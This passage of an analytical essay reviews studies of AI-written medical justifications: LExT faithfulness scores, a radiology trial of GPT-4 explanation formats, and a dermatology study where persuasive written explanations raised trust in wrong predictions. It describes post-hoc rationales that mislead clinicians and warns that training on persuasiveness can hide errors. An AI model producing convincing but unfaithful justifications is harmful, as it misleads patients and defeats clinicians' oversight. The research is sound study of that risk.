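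LExT's faithfulness measures are also questionable. A model gains marks on counterfactual stability by following a reversed explanation, but Afolabi and colleagues count similar behaviour, following a wrong hint, as a failure. Contextual faithfulness penalises a model that can still answer correctly from the remaining facts. Meditron did fairly well on that measure on QPain (0.59) partly because it often replied "Unknown" by default. The published totals also don't match their parts. For example, Llama 3's three faithfulness measures on QPain average 0.46, not the published 0.58. LExT is therefore more useful as an argument for reporting the two qualities separately than as a ranking of models.

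### Does an auditor need a faithful justification?

An auditor could reply that it doesn't matter what produced the decision, because anyone can check justification A against the chart and the rule, and if the argument holds, the decision is right. A mathematician can likewise check a proof without knowing how its author found it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the related argument that verifying an AI system's outputs is more reliable than explaining them.

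This reply is convincing for surveillance, where a written rule settles each case and the auditor can check every fact the rule depends on. It is weaker for a diagnosis that depends on weighing evidence, because the justification may omit a finding that counts against the diagnosis. To catch the omission, the auditor would have to read the whole chart, which the justification was meant to make unnecessary.

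A high score covers only the justifications that someone checks. If a hospital reads 50 sound justifications and then trusts the next 5,000 decisions, it is assuming that the justifications were faithful, meaning that the model reached those 50 decisions for the reasons given, and that it will use the same reasons again. Altering dates in charts and seeing how the decisions change would test the decisions more directly than reading justifications does.

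*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes explaining the current answer from identifying what realistic change would make a different answer appropriate. A hospital that wants to predict how a model will handle new patients needs evidence that the model can do both.

### The radiology experiment

Whether a justification helps its reader is separate from whether it is faithful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases (2,020 assessments). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

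One group of radiologists had no help, and the other three groups each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format. The standard format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the third explained one diagnosis step by step.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% interval) |
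|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step explanations also beat the standard format by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7 points. The team concludes that seeing the reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists followed the advice only partly support this:

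| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Standard | Five diagnoses (first choice) | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often when it came step by step than when it came as a list, but about as often as when it came with almost no explanation. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). This suggests that they were mostly judging the diagnosis and either missed the errors in the explanation or ignored them.

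Part of the 12.2-point gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step than in the standard format. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was right. But when the team used only the cases on which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with the standard format and 77.6% without advice. The team reports no significant effect of step-by-step explanations in that comparison, which also excluded the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

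The experiment used 20 cases and an older model that got four to seven of them wrong. The results are promising evidence that the format matters, but they only weakly support the claim that explanations help doctors catch errors.

### The dermatology study

Explanations had a more worrying effect on people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to decide whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image-reading AI predicted the answer for each image and got 10 right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

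Each participant saw the prediction in one of four formats, and their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Format | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They had the best average effect of the four (+7.7) because the AI was usually right. If it had been right on only half of the images and people had responded the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the prediction alone by 3.

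When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Zewe's MIT report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that they were more confident in their wrong answers and found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each image. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 points with the AI's prediction alone, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians. Written explanations made them slightly more confident, but their confidence also matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

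Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. This is plausible, and medical students did rely on the AI more than physicians did on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A task that doctors usually get right would better test whether they resist wrong advice.

### Why persuasive text can do harm

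In the dermatology study, one AI model made the prediction and GPT-4V wrote the reasons afterwards, so those reasons could not show what had produced the prediction. GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the image, but more often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the first model misclassified a harmless but unusual mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

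Xu and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade because they take little effort to follow. A reader has to interpret a heat map or compare similar images, but a written explanation links the features to a conclusion. Once it mentions an irregular border, the reader may see one in an unclear image. Xu and colleagues also suggest that lay people use the explanation to form an opinion, while doctors check it against the opinion they already have.

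That protection may disappear when an expert has nothing else to check. Palacios and colleagues gave two specialists 63 of Cedar's justifications without its predictions or the rest of the chart. The specialists inferred Cedar's prediction about nine times in ten. Cedar was wrong in 31 of these cases, and in 24 of them both specialists made the same wrong prediction. Yet they gave the justifications average scores of 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5 for usefulness. The cited values were almost all real, so a check for invented facts would have found nothing wrong.

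A wrong answer can continue to cause harm after the decision. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a patient who arrives at an appointment convinced by an AI's wrong answer. The doctor then has to find the real problem and persuade the patient that the AI was wrong.

### What this means for rewarding fluency

A rubric that gives marks for being convincing can give a high score to the justification for a wrong decision. Developers who train a model on those scores could make its errors harder to notice. Clarity is still worth scoring, because clinicians can't check a justification they can't understand. Beyond clarity, marks should go to details that make checking easier, such as the source and date of each fact and the strongest evidence against the decision.

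Developers should also measure how justifications affect readers separately for right and wrong decisions. They could show clinicians a known mix of both and count how often the clinicians accept each. If a new format raises acceptance of right decisions from 80% to 90% and of wrong ones from 30% to 40%, it has made the text more persuasive without helping readers tell the two apart. Average accuracy could still rise, because most of the decisions would be right.

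Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In their study, people tended to defer to the AI more when they saw its diagnosis first, and among physicians this increase was largest with written explanations. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy, and the radiology team cites research in which advice helped more when physicians received it before forming a view. A hospital should therefore test both orders with its own staff, including on cases where the model is wrong.
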